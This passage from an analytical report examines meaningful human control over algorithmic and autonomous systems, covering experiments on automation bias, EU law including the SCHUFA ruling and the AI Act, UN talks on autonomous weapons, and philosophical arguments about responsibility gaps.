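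A randomized trial like this can show how much an output changes what people decide. If decisions hardly differ between the two groups of cases, judges are not simply following the algorithm. But a judge may leave her decisions unchanged because she weighs each recommendation and finds it unpersuasive, or because she never reads it, so the trial does not show whether she can recognize a wrong score.

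Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) tried to measure control itself. In February 2021, when people in the Netherlands feared that hospitals would run out of beds, 21 volunteers without medical training played a physician in a simulated emergency unit. In each round they assigned 16 patients to intensive care, an ordinary ward or treatment at home. With three intensive care beds and six ward beds, they could not give everyone the care the guidelines recommended.

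All the volunteers first worked alone, then tried three ways of working with an AI agent, in random order. In one, the agent gave statistics and advice, and the volunteer decided. In another, the volunteer assigned some patients to the agent and decided about the rest. In the third, the agent decided about every patient, following the guidelines and a set of values the volunteer had given it beforehand.

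A medical expert had judged which decisions complied with the guidelines, and overall 54% did. Compliance was highest when the volunteer and the agent divided the patients between them, and second highest when the agent only advised. When the agent decided for every patient, compliance was not significantly better than when volunteers worked alone. Practice may account for some of the improvement in the other two arrangements, because every volunteer had worked alone first.

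The volunteers' ratings of their control did not differ significantly between the arrangements, although according to the paper's abstract they could exercise more control when the agent advised them or shared the work. They felt roughly as much in control when they could no longer influence any decision. With only 21 people, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference. Still, the result gives organizations reason to doubt that their staff have control just because they say they feel in control.

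Compliance with guidelines isn't proof of human control either, because a machine that followed them perfectly by itself would score 100% with no human involved. Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that compliance is only a weak sign of control. They also checked whether decisions matched the volunteers' own values, such as giving priority to younger patients, and found no relationship in any arrangement. The measure probably failed, since there was no relationship even when volunteers decided everything themselves. The team suspects the problem was how it asked about values.

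Organizations often hope that more human control will make staff trust a system and use it. Zysk, Markus and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Direct and Third-Party Control*, tested this with 181 people who played a team leader hiring someone. Each participant rated three applicants, saw what seemed to be an AI system's rating of each, and then gave a final rating. The researchers measured the weight of advice, which is the change in a participant's rating divided by the distance between the first rating and the advice. A participant who first gives an applicant 40 points, sees a rating of 80 and ends at 50 has a weight of advice of 10/40, or 0.25.

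The participants were in four groups, which differed in what they knew about the advice or could do beforehand:

| Group | Participants | Average weight of advice | Final rating if the first was 40 and the advice 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the advice with no further control | 46 | 0.06 | about 42 |
| Could set the system's priorities | 44 | 0.30 | 52 |
| Got the advice from a colleague who had used the system | 47 | 0.25 | 50 |
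| Learned that an experienced colleague had verified the advice | 44 | 0.33 | about 53 |

Only the group with verified advice differed significantly from the first group. The group that could set priorities came close to a significant difference, so the experiment doesn't rule out an effect of setting priorities. The overall difference among the groups was only just significant, and the statistics reported for it fit a sample of 187 people, not 181, so the finding needs replication.

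Control over the machine was an illusion in this experiment. Zysk and colleagues had written all the recommendations in advance, the priorities changed nothing, and no colleague had verified anything. Participants in all four groups had the same overall control over the final rating, because they could give whatever rating they liked. The groups differed in whether participants believed that somebody had control over the machine, and those who believed this relied on the advice more. That is sensible if a colleague has checked the advice carefully, but if she has only glanced at it, her name on it makes the next person less likely to catch an error.

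When the person sees the output may also matter. Zysk and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people gave algorithmic advice much more weight when they saw it before making up their minds. Caseworkers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of child abuse to follow up, felt tempted to adjust their own estimates of risk to match a program's. A caseworker who does this loses the independent judgement that might have helped her notice that the program was wrong. Writing down her own estimate before she sees the program's would at least preserve that judgement, though researchers still need to test how much this helps in practice.

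### Giving operators reasons to disagree

Telling people to be more critical of the machine's output does little good if they have no independent information to check it against. Some philosophers therefore propose giving them defeaters, epistemologists' term for reasons against accepting a belief.

Suppose a program marks a parent's application for childcare benefit as probably fraudulent, and an official has to decide whether to stop the payments. She might learn that the program had data on few parents with two part-time jobs and is often wrong about them. This is an undercutting defeater, a reason to distrust the output that doesn't show the parent is honest. Or she might see that the nursery's invoices match the hours on the application, which is evidence that the output is false and so a rebutting defeater.

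The philosophers suggest that designers work out how a system might go wrong and then provide a defeater for each kind of error. They apply the idea to an algorithm that the Dutch tax agency used to classify risk. If gaps in the training data could mislead the program, it can warn the official when a case is unlike those data. If the program relies on records that may be out of date, it can show her them and their dates so she can ask the parent for newer ones.

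The official also needs the authority to act on what she learns. Suppose she can stop the payments with one click, but can clear a marked application only by writing a two-page justification and getting a supervisor's signature. She has formal authority to clear it, but doing so takes an hour, and her name will be on the justification if the parent later proves dishonest. An agency that wanted her to judge freely could ask for reasons in a random sample of all decisions, including those where she followed the program.

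Designers can prepare defeaters only for errors they foresee. The EDPS recommends showing operators how confident a system is in each output. Low confidence is a useful reason for doubt, but a system can also be highly confident in an output that is badly wrong, as the Soviet satellite system was in 1983. Petrov's doubts came partly from his general knowledge of how an attack would look, which no designer had put on his screen. Operators therefore need their own knowledge of the subject as well as defeaters.

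### What the person being judged can do

Even if the official can recognize and correct every error, the parent whose benefit is at stake may have no control. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticizes research on human oversight for concentrating on the professional who uses the system, and argues that it matters at least as much whether the person subject to the decision can understand, question and influence it.

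Some researchers have tried to give people influence over decisions about them through recourse, the ability to reverse an unfavourable decision by changing something within their power. Suppose a lender requires applicants to score 60 points. Its program gives each applicant 40 points, plus 2 for each full year in their current job and 10 if they have missed no payment in the past year. An applicant who has just completed three years in her job and missed a payment two months ago has 46 points.

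In ten months the missed payment will no longer count against her, and she will have 56 points. Two months later she will complete her fourth year in the job and have 58. She will reach 60 only after two years, provided she keeps her job, misses no payments and the lender doesn't change the formula. Telling her she is 14 points short is accurate, but it gives her little control if she needs the loan this winter. Ji describes later research on recourse that addresses such problems by looking for changes people can actually make and for a lasting ability to reverse decisions, instead of a single lucky route.

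This kind of recourse also assumes that the program is right about her. If it has wrongly matched her with someone with the same name, she needs a way to correct the record, not to improve her conduct. The lender's employee may be able to help, but only if she can reach him and he has the authority to change the result.

Ji also objects that recourse begins after somebody else has decided what counts as success. Suppose an employment office's program lists three training courses for an unemployed woman but omits a fourth that would have suited her better. She can appeal if she fails to get a place on a listed course, but she can't contest the list, and she never hears of the fourth course. This matters most for people with little money and few advisers, because following a bad recommendation harms them most.

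A person being judged cannot reasonably demand overall control over the decision. A borrower who could obtain a loan whatever the lender thought would not be applying for one, and human lenders never gave applicants that power either. She can reasonably ask for a way to have errors found and corrected. She can also protect herself by going to another lender, but only if that lender judges differently. If every bank relies on the same agency's score, an error in that score will affect her application at all of them.

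### Where European law draws the line

A case about such a score reached the EU's Court of Justice. The EU's data protection regulation, the GDPR, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that significantly affect people. Wilson and colleagues expect most AI systems to fall outside this rule because a person takes some part in the decision. Organizations therefore have a reason to add a person at the end of the process, even if that person changes nothing.

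In the court case, a lender had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. On 7 December 2023 the court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding about the contract.

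The court was worried about a gap in legal protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Under the ruling, such a score is unlawful unless one of the GDPR's exceptions applies. If the exception is a contract or the applicant's consent, the applicant has the right to human intervention, to state her view and to contest the result.

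The judges thus focused on what settles the outcome rather than on the employee who signs the refusal. But their test is not quite the same as asking whether the employee has overall control. A bank whose staff examine every score carefully, and follow nearly all of them because they are good, might still draw strongly on the scores. The ruling would then cover a decision that people controlled. That seems right, because the rule is meant to protect the applicant, who needs an explanation just as much whether the bank followed the score after careful thought or without any. The EDPS similarly recommends that organizations whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it decided by itself.

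The court did not decide how much reliance on a score is too much. In the case before it, a poor score led to refusal almost every time. A bank that rejects 70% of applicants with poor scores, and accepts the rest after an interview, would be harder to judge.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with the overseer instead of the applicant. It applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, including those that assess creditworthiness, select job applicants or help judges. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can decide not to use them in a particular situation, or can "disregard, override or reverse" their output, which gives overseers overall control over the outcome. Overseers must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure, which gives them direct control over the machine.

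When a system only advises, a person controls the outcome mainly through the power to disregard its advice, because a bank employee who stops the scoring program must still decide about the applicant.

The article also requires that overseers be able to understand the system's limitations and remain aware of automation bias. Warnings have achieved little in experiments, so awareness alone will probably not change much. Another, more demanding article of the Act requires organizations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article requires anyone to measure how often overseers catch a wrong output, so an organization could meet the formal requirements with staff who rarely catch one.

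For systems that identify people from a distance, such as by their faces, the Act generally requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it. Separate checks matter because people who share a monitoring task tend to make less effort, each relying on the other. If the second person can see that the first has confirmed the match, the second check adds much less.

Article 14's duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports two new dates for high-risk systems. The duties will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use, such as credit scoring, recruitment and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need a safety assessment, such as medical devices. The GDPR's rule on automated decisions already applies, so an applicant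 whom a bank refuses today can rely on the SCHUFA ruling, but the bank's employee has to wait until December 2027 for a legal guarantee that she can override the score.

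## Where does human control lie when a weapon selects its own targets?

The EU's AI Act does not cover systems that armed forces use only for military purposes, so its rules on overriding a machine do not apply to weapons. Governments have argued separately about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, at UN meetings in Geneva. Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. That person may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026).

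Some people want a human to control the weapon during each attack. Others think it is enough for people to control the decisions that lead to the attack and to limit its possible effects.

### A human decision for every attack

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British campaign group. In 2013 the group urged the British government to make "meaningful human control over individual attacks" the centre of efforts to prohibit fully autonomous weapons. The philosopher Wood (2026) quotes this demand to criticize it, and also quotes Human Rights Watch, which wrote in 2016 that people should control individual attacks, "not simply overall operations".

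The group Article 36 said that a person who presses "fire" because a computer tells her to, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not control the attack in any substantive sense. To control it, she must be able to judge that particular strike and prevent it, so the group was asking for overall control over every strike. If a weapon fires by itself, its designers must therefore build in a human step, or at least a way to stop the weapon in time.

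Wood calls a rule requiring human intervention in every attack a ban in disguise. If an autonomous weapon is defined as one that attacks without human intervention, the rule forbids all such weapons. This is a fair complaint against anyone who presents the rule as a condition for using them, but it doesn't apply to Human Rights Watch, which said openly that only a ban would guarantee the control it wanted.

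Wood also objects that the rule would forbid too much. Many missile-defense systems, some decades old, fire without waiting for a person because a person would be too slow. The rule might even forbid weapons with no autonomy. If a rocket releases several warheads over an area and each hits something different, it is unclear whether that is one attack or several, and whoever fired the rocket cannot foresee exactly what will be underneath when it opens. In the law of war, "attack" can also mean a larger concerted operation, so people who demand control over individual attacks have to say how large an attack is.

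### The wider loop

Soldiers describe a person as "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack without her, and "on the loop" if it attacks by itself but she can override it. A weapon is "off the loop" if nobody can guide or override it after launch.

In 2015 two bodies that advise the Dutch government, one on international affairs and one on international law, argued that people could control even a weapon of this last kind. Before launch, people decide what the attack should achieve, what to attack and with which weapon. They estimate the harm to civilians, and a commander gives the order to deploy. The advisers said these people are in a "wider loop", which covers the whole targeting process and not just the moment of firing.

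On this view, a commander who could not stop the weapon at the last second may still have decided whether there would be an attack. Deciding to deploy the weapon and setting its limits beforehand are both forms of direct control, but they end at launch if nobody can reach the weapon afterwards.

### An F-16 on a cloudy night

Defenders of the wider loop can point out that pilots of ordinary aircraft often decide very little when they release a bomb. The legal scholar Merel Ekelhof describes such a case in *Autonomous weapons*, a post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes respect for the laws of war. The post is part of a research project for which she spoke to more than 50 people who work on military targeting.

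In her example, an F-16 pilot has orders to bomb a military compound at night, in heavy rain and under thick cloud. Her bombs steer themselves by satellite to coordinates that she gives them. Before take-off she receives a description of the compound, its coordinates, the exact points to hit, a recommended choice of weapons, a weather forecast and an estimate of the harm to civilians, which is low if she follows the prescribed precautions. Then she goes through six phases:

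| Phase | What the pilot does | What she relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Find | Flies to the area from which the bombs can reach the compound | Coordinates in the aircraft's computer |
| Fix | Normally does not see the compound | Officers who approved the target before take-off, and the guidance systems |
| Track | Keeps flying, since a compound does not move | The same coordinates |
| Target | Loads the coordinates into the aircraft, if she has not done so already | Intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander, who have checked that the target is lawful |
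| Engage | Presses the release switch | A computer that suggests the best moment, and satellites that guide the bombs |
| Assess | Reports what she can about the hit | Other people, who may have to gather more information later |

The pilot never collects intelligence about the compound or analyses whether the attack is legal. Because the risk to civilians is low, she may not have to ask for permission before releasing the bombs.

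She can still keep her finger off the switch, so she decides whether the bombs fall. But if the officers have mistaken a school for the compound, she cannot see that through the clouds. She therefore has hardly any control over whether the bombs fall on a lawful target. The people who chose and checked the target have that control, and none of them is in the aircraft.

Ekelhof would ask whether the armed forces as an organization control the critical decisions about targets. She concludes that asking whether the pilot has meaningful control over the weapon may be the wrong question. She uses the term "distributed control" because many people make the targeting decisions at different times. For example, an officer may approve a target before anyone has thought about which weapon to use.

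Her case is a serious problem for the view that control of a weapon means an informed decision at the moment of release, because few governments would accept that they had lost control of a routine bombing mission. One could instead conclude that the pilot ought to know more. Distributed control also lets people rely on one another's checks, so if a clerk copies a wrong digit into the coordinates, everyone after him may carry out the mission perfectly and destroy the wrong building.

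The case also differs from an autonomous attack because the F-16's planners chose this compound and had overall control over whether it was bombed. Planners who send out an autonomous weapon choose a description, such as "tanks in this valley", and the weapon attacks whatever its sensors match to that description. They have no such control over any particular vehicle, because they don't know which vehicles the weapon will find.

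### Is control at the planning stage enough?

*Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2020) argues that treating control at the planning stage as sufficient is too permissive. Commanders plan every attack, so if planning were enough, a weapon that searches a crowded town for hours could count as under human control, just like one that fires at a missile over the open sea.

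Human control is meant to prevent a malfunction from turning into an attack on civilians, keep somebody answerable for what happens, and leave decisions about people's lives to beings capable of moral judgement. After launch, a planner cannot prevent such an attack if the weapon starts to fail in a way she did not foresee.

Amoroso and Tamburrini would require different degrees of human control for different weapons, using a five-level scale proposed by the roboticist Noel Sharkey. At the first and strictest level, a person finds and selects the targets. At the second, a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them. At the third, the program selects a target and a person must approve it. At the fourth, the program attacks unless a person vetoes the target within a limited time. At the fifth, the program attacks without human involvement. Amoroso and Tamburrini would make one of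 the first two levels the default, but states could agree on exceptions that depend on the weapon, its task and where it operates. For example, the crew of a warship might need only a veto over a gun that shoots down missiles.

This is more plausible than a single rule for all weapons, and it leaves those who want less control to justify it. But a veto over an anti-missile gun is little use if the missile arrives in six seconds and the crew need ten to understand what the gun is aiming at. It would then be more honest to accept that nobody controls the individual shot, and to defend the gun by arguing that it can hardly hit anything except missiles.

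### Limits fixed before launch

Wood thinks this kind of defence works for many more weapons. He argues that a weapon can remain under meaningful human control even after people can no longer recall it, as long as they have set suitable limits in advance. He borrows Sean Welsh's distinction between the "policy loop", in which people set the rules that the weapon follows, and the "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood thinks people need to be in the policy loop but not in the firing loop.

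The hardware sets some limits. A drone that carries one grenade cannot bring down a tall building, and a drone with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Commanders can add operational limits by choosing where and when to launch the weapon and programming it to switch off after, say, an hour. They can also set its targeting rules, such as how closely an object must match a description, which sensors must confirm the match, and which markings identify objects the weapon must never attack.

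One of Wood's examples is a weapon that recognizes tanks by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer or a large tractor. A commander who knows this can keep it away from farms and building sites, or use it only at night, when the farmers are asleep. If it also has a camera, she can require the camera to confirm the target. But if she requires every sensor to agree, the weapon may miss a tank on soft ground because it causes too little vibration.

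A rough calculation shows how much such limits can matter. Suppose that a tractor crosses each square kilometre of farmland once every ten hours on average, that tractors arrive independently, and that the weapon attacks every tractor it meets. If it searches *A* square kilometres for *h* hours, it will meet 0.1*Ah* tractors on average, and the probability that it attacks at least one is 1 − *e*^(−0.1*Ah*). If a camera correctly rules out 90% of the tractors, the average number attacked falls to 0.01*Ah*.

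| Search | Chance of attacking a tractor | Chance with the camera |
|---|---|---|
| 1 square kilometre for 1 hour | about 10% | about 1% |
| 4 square kilometres for 6 hours | about 91% | about 21% |

The commander in this example has direct control until the launch and uses it to shape what happens afterward. Unless the weapon malfunctions, she can make sure it hits nothing outside the area. Inside the area, she can only influence the odds. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the attack would achieve and how well she knows the habits of the local farmers.

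Wood attaches several conditions to his argument. He assumes that the people who deploy the weapon act in good faith and understand its weaknesses. He wants narrow limits on time and place, and he excludes weapons that go on learning after launch, because their behaviour might change from what people had tested. He also says he is not recommending autonomous weapons, which may be wrong for other reasons.

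### The thermostat and the visitor

Wood's argument depends on a distinction between two ways of using a machine. A "will-extending" system carries out what its user has decided, while a "will-offloading" system makes all or most of the decision and the user accepts it.

He illustrates the first with the thermostat in his office. He sets it to 72°F (about 22°C), and it turns the heating or air conditioning on and off without further input from him. He still controls the temperature, because the thermostat does what he wanted. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, he has guidance control, meaning roughly that he acts through a mechanism of his own that responds to reasons.

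Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat that measures how warm he feels and learns from experience. One day he wears a thick sweater, so it cools the room. A colleague whose illness makes cold dangerous is coming for a meeting, but the thermostat has no information about him. Wood says the thermostat is still under his meaningful control, even if he can change its settings only early in the morning, and that he has simply forgotten his colleague.

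Wood uses the thermostat as a counterexample to the best-known philosophical account of meaningful human control, which requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who developed this account, conclude that autonomous weapons would fail the test. Wood replies that no law requires a weapon to respond to reasons. A rifle doesn't, and a soldier who fires one blindly into the air still controls it, although he is criminally negligent.

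Wood is right that a person can be at fault for what a machine does while she cannot control it. But suppose the colleague announces his visit at noon. Wood could not have taken him into account that morning, and he cannot change the thermostat until the next day. He can still move the meeting to a warmer room, so he has overall control over whether his colleague sits in the cold, even though he cannot control the thermostat. A commander whose weapon is already searching a valley rarely has such an alternative. If she learns that a farmer has driven into the valley, she may have no way to call off the weapon or warn him.

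### When circumstances change after launch

Wood answers that circumstances can always change, even between the firing of a bullet and its impact. A soldier who throws a grenade at enemies inside a house knows that a civilian might be in there too. If a civilian dies, that does not mean the soldier had no control over the grenade. Wood writes that using a risky tool implies "only that one does not control outcomes".

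A bullet is in the air for a second or two, but an autonomous weapon may search for hours, so much more can change before it strikes. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while. An army may lawfully attack the bus during that time. If the bus goes back to carrying civilians before the weapon arrives, the weapon will kill people whom the law protects, even though the commander's judgement was correct when she made it. A tank or a warship doesn't become a civilian object within hours, so the ICRC wants to restrict autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature.

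People's status as lawful targets can change faster than that of any other target. A soldier who may lawfully be attacked at one moment may be wounded or surrendering the next. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a serious risk of breaking the law, and wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people. The speed of these changes is a better reason to treat anti-personnel weapons differently from anti-tank weapons than a general feeling about machines that kill, because it limits how long a commander's judgement about a target stays correct.

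Diplomats disagreed about the same problem at the UN talks in late summer 2026. According to the automatic transcript in the UN's *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Norway pointed out that the law requires armed forces to take constant care to spare civilians, so they must reassess an attack when circumstances change. A judgement made before activation would therefore only sometimes be enough. Norway also wanted the text to mention limits on how many times a weapon may attack before somebody must reauthorize it.

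Singapore objected to a proposal that people should be able to give effect to their judgement throughout a weapon's operation, arguing that nobody can intervene meaningfully when missiles are seconds away. Norway replied that people must be able to apply a new judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, and that it was not asking for constant control. A rule between these positions could require a radio link or a short time limit for a weapon that searches for hours, but neither for a missile defence system.

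The ICRC told the same meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, but does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself. Wood defends control over the tool and gives up control over the outcome, but in practice the two positions are closer than they sound, because both rely on limits that people set beforehand. If a weapon's effects are unpredictable, the ICRC would say that its user lacks the control the law requires, whereas Wood would say that she controls the weapon but may well break the law by launching it.

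### Machines that propose targets

Military decision-support systems search drone footage, intercepted messages and other data for possible targets, but they don't carry out attacks. People decide whether to strike, so these systems seem to leave humans with much more control than autonomous weapons do.

Wood thinks target-proposing programs can be worse than autonomous weapons. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon has to work out beforehand what it should attack, who else might be nearby and which limits it needs. An analyst using a target-proposing program sees its answer before she starts to think about the target, if she thinks about it at all. Automation bias makes her likely to agree, especially if she believes the program has considered more information than she could. She may approve every strike yet decide almost nothing, which Wood describes as offloading her will.

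One might argue that the program extends a senior officer's will, because the officer sets its criteria just as a commander sets the limits of an autonomous weapon. Wood insists that the two differ in kind, because a human plainly plans the weapon's attack but comes to the program's proposal only after the machine has chosen. This is not entirely convincing, since a tired commander can launch a weapon with whatever settings the last unit used, and a careful analyst can scrutinize a proposal. Wood himself grants that design and training can make a target-proposing program improve human judgement. His distinction therefore applies better to how people use machines than to types of machine.

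Human control depends heavily on how much time people have to check each target. Consider an analyst who receives 480 proposed targets in an eight-hour shift, one a minute. Checking a proposal against independent evidence takes her 20 minutes, so she can check 24. If she approves the other 456 unchecked and 5% of them are wrong, she will approve about 23 wrong targets. Her superiors can still truthfully say that a human approved every strike. She could instead reject every target she has no time to check, which would preserve her control over the outcome, but the army would then get at most 24 targets a day from her, which might defeat the purpose of buying the program.

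Such programs also weaken the case for the wider loop. The F-16 pilot could rely on her briefing because intelligence staff, lawyers and a commander had examined the target. If a program chose the compound and an officer approved it within a minute, the careful decision she relies on may never have been made, yet every step in the table above would look the same to the pilot.

Outsiders can seldom tell how closely people examine targets in current wars. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which draws on Reuters, reports concern about weapons with autonomous functions in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Anews reports that public information does not always establish how involved humans were in individual attacks. An army's statement that a human made the decision is hard to check without knowing how long that person had to decide, what other information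 they could look at and how often they rejected targets.

### What governments have agreed so far

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with 128 member states that restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts tried to agree on the elements of a possible instrument on lethal autonomous weapons.

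Much of the argument was about wording. The draft *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025) used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". At the last session, which began on 31 August 2026, the chair proposed "control and human judgment" instead, and added that people could exercise control "directly or indirectly". According to the UN transcript, Israel welcomed the new word order because the old phrase might suggest that people must control a weapon continuously while it operates. Pakistan complained that if only the judgement is explicitly human, a reader might think that a machine could control itself.

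The delegates' use of "indirect" control included limits that people set before an attack on its area, duration and types of target. Under this report's definitions, setting these limits is direct control exercised early.

The chair's draft also required people to determine, from the effects they anticipated, that an attack would be lawful. Israel thought this went too far, because it might require a human decision about each use. Pakistan thought it did not go far enough, because a commander could satisfy the rule by concluding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if she had no means of restraining the weapon. Pakistan distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. This distinction is useful for the whole debate because a person can be very careful and still have no control.

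The group adopted its report by consensus at the end of that session. A week later, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told a preparatory meeting that the report requires control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, according to the UN's transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The report also requires that people be able to understand how such weapons will be used and what effects to expect.

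The report defines autonomous weapons by what they can do, whatever their designers intended. Shortly before the adoption, the chair explained in another UN session that a weapon falls under the definition if people give it a class of targets and it determines which objects to attack. He contrasted this with a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation, that the attack's planners have chosen. The definition thus seems to distinguish the F-16's compound from the tanks in the valley. Programs that only propose targets appear to fall outside it because they do not attack anything, however briefly a human looks at their proposals.

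The text mainly protects control over the effects of an attack, which is closer to overall control than to direct control. It does not clearly guarantee that anybody can stop a weapon after launch. Before joining the consensus, Turkey stated for the record that the text should not be read as requiring constant direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia said at the preparatory meeting that states should choose their own forms and methods of control.

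Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others weakened the report. The final version no longer mentions the design and development of weapons, ethical considerations, or requirements that weapons be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Losing the requirements for predictability and reliability matters most for control over effects, because a commander cannot limit effects she cannot foresee. The requirement that people understand what effects to expect may partly make up for this, depending on how strictly governments interpret it.

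At the treaty's review conference in Geneva in November 2026, about 100 countries supported adopting binding rules fairly soon. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press. The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the expert group has two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted that governments had not agreed to negotiate a binding treaty at once. Without such a treaty, autonomous weapons fall under the same law of armed conflict as all other weapons, and each government decides for itself how much human control that law requires.

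## Who is responsible when control of the machine and control of the outcome lie in different hands?

When an autonomous weapon kills a farmer, or people drown in a flood that a forecast failed to predict, others ask who is to blame. The engineers can answer that they didn't decide to attack or to leave the town unevacuated. The commander or the mayor can answer that she could not have corrected the machine. Some philosophers think both answers can be good, and that nobody is to blame in such cases.

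### The argument for a responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the way people ordinarily divide responsibility for machines. The operator is responsible for what a machine does as long as it works as the manufacturer specified, and otherwise the manufacturer is. If a man burns down his house with a candle, he is at fault, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody who lights a candle expects an explosion. Matthias thinks that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator, because the operator learns from it what the machine will do.

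Machines that keep learning after delivery disrupt this division because nobody can write such a manual for them. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting and a considerable financial loss follows. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings in use. The delay is not an ordinary defect either, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept that sometimes nobody is responsible for what they do.

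Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asked the same question about war crimes. He considered the people who designed or programmed an autonomous weapon, who built it to make its own choices; the officer who ordered its use, who could not predict those choices; and the machine itself, which nobody can meaningfully punish. According to Schieman's summary, Sparrow concluded that no autonomous weapon could satisfy the rules of just conduct in war, insofar as these require somebody to be responsible for unjustified killing.

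The argument that Matthias and Sparrow share has roughly these steps:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had enough control over it.
2. If a machine caused the harm, she had enough control over the harm only if she had enough control over what the machine did.
3. Nobody had enough control over what this machine did.
4. So it is not fair to blame anybody for the harm.
5. The harm calls for blame.
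6. So there is a responsibility gap.

The second step assumes that responsibility requires direct control. This is false of the mayor of the river town, who can keep people at home or send them away whatever the flood model forecasts. It seems obvious with the lift because nothing comes between the lift's choice of floor and the executive's wait. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarizes Matthias as saying that the less people can directly control or intervene in a technology, the less others can reasonably hold them responsible for it. That may be true of responsibility for the technology but not for what happens afterwards.

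Matthias noticed this possibility himself. Another of his examples is a program that looks for lung cancer in images of cells, designed for places without an experienced pathologist. In a footnote he mentions what he calls the trivial solution, in which an expert verifies every diagnosis and takes responsibility for it. He sets it aside because nobody would need the program if such an expert were available. That was a reasonable objection for this program, but hospitals, banks and armies now use machines alongside experts. His argument therefore doesn't cover people who can really check the output, although the experiments with radiologists suggest that fewer people can do so than their job descriptions imply.

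### From reasons to action, and from action to outcome

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's 1998 theory helps explain why responsibility doesn't always require direct control of a machine. They hold that responsibility requires guidance control. For an outcome that can come about in several ways, they test for this control in two stages, first from a person's reasons to her action and then from her action to the outcome.

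At the first stage, the action must come from a mechanism that is the person's own and that responds to reasons. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) gives the example of an agoraphobic who sees that somebody in the street needs help. He knows he ought to go out, but his phobia makes it extremely difficult, so his way of deciding does not respond properly to a strong reason. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but not through a mechanism of her own. By contrast, a person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is still responsible for the decision, because she chose to rely on chance.

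A mayor who resolves to always follow the forecast has also chosen how to decide. She has a better excuse than the person with the coin, because the forecast is usually right. But if she keeps following it after good evidence that it has failed, she can't put all the blame on the model.

At the second stage, the outcome must be sensitive to what the person does. Van de Poel and Sand quote the condition in full. Roughly, it is met if a different action would have led to a different outcome, keeping the actual process as it was and ignoring any intervention that did not take place.

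Suppose the mayor keeps everyone at home because an evacuation would lose her votes. She doesn't know that the governor of the province would have cancelled any evacuation order. She could not have emptied the town, so she did not have overall control. But the governor never intervened, and if we leave him out, an order from her would have emptied the town, so she is responsible for people staying. This seems right, because she didn't know about the governor and acted for bad reasons of her own.

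Fischer and Ravizza therefore require less than overall control. Someone who has overall control normally passes the second stage, so whether she is to blame depends on how she made her decision and whether she could have foreseen the harm. Blame does not require control over the machine, so the mayor can be fully to blame for keeping the town at home even though she has no direct control over the model.

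The second stage has a problem when several people act separately. Suppose three gauge-keepers live along the river, and an alarm rings in the town if at least two of them report high water. One night all three fall asleep. Each can truthfully say that her report would have made no difference, because one report would not have set off the alarm. On Fischer and Ravizza's condition, none of them is responsible for the alarm's failure to ring.

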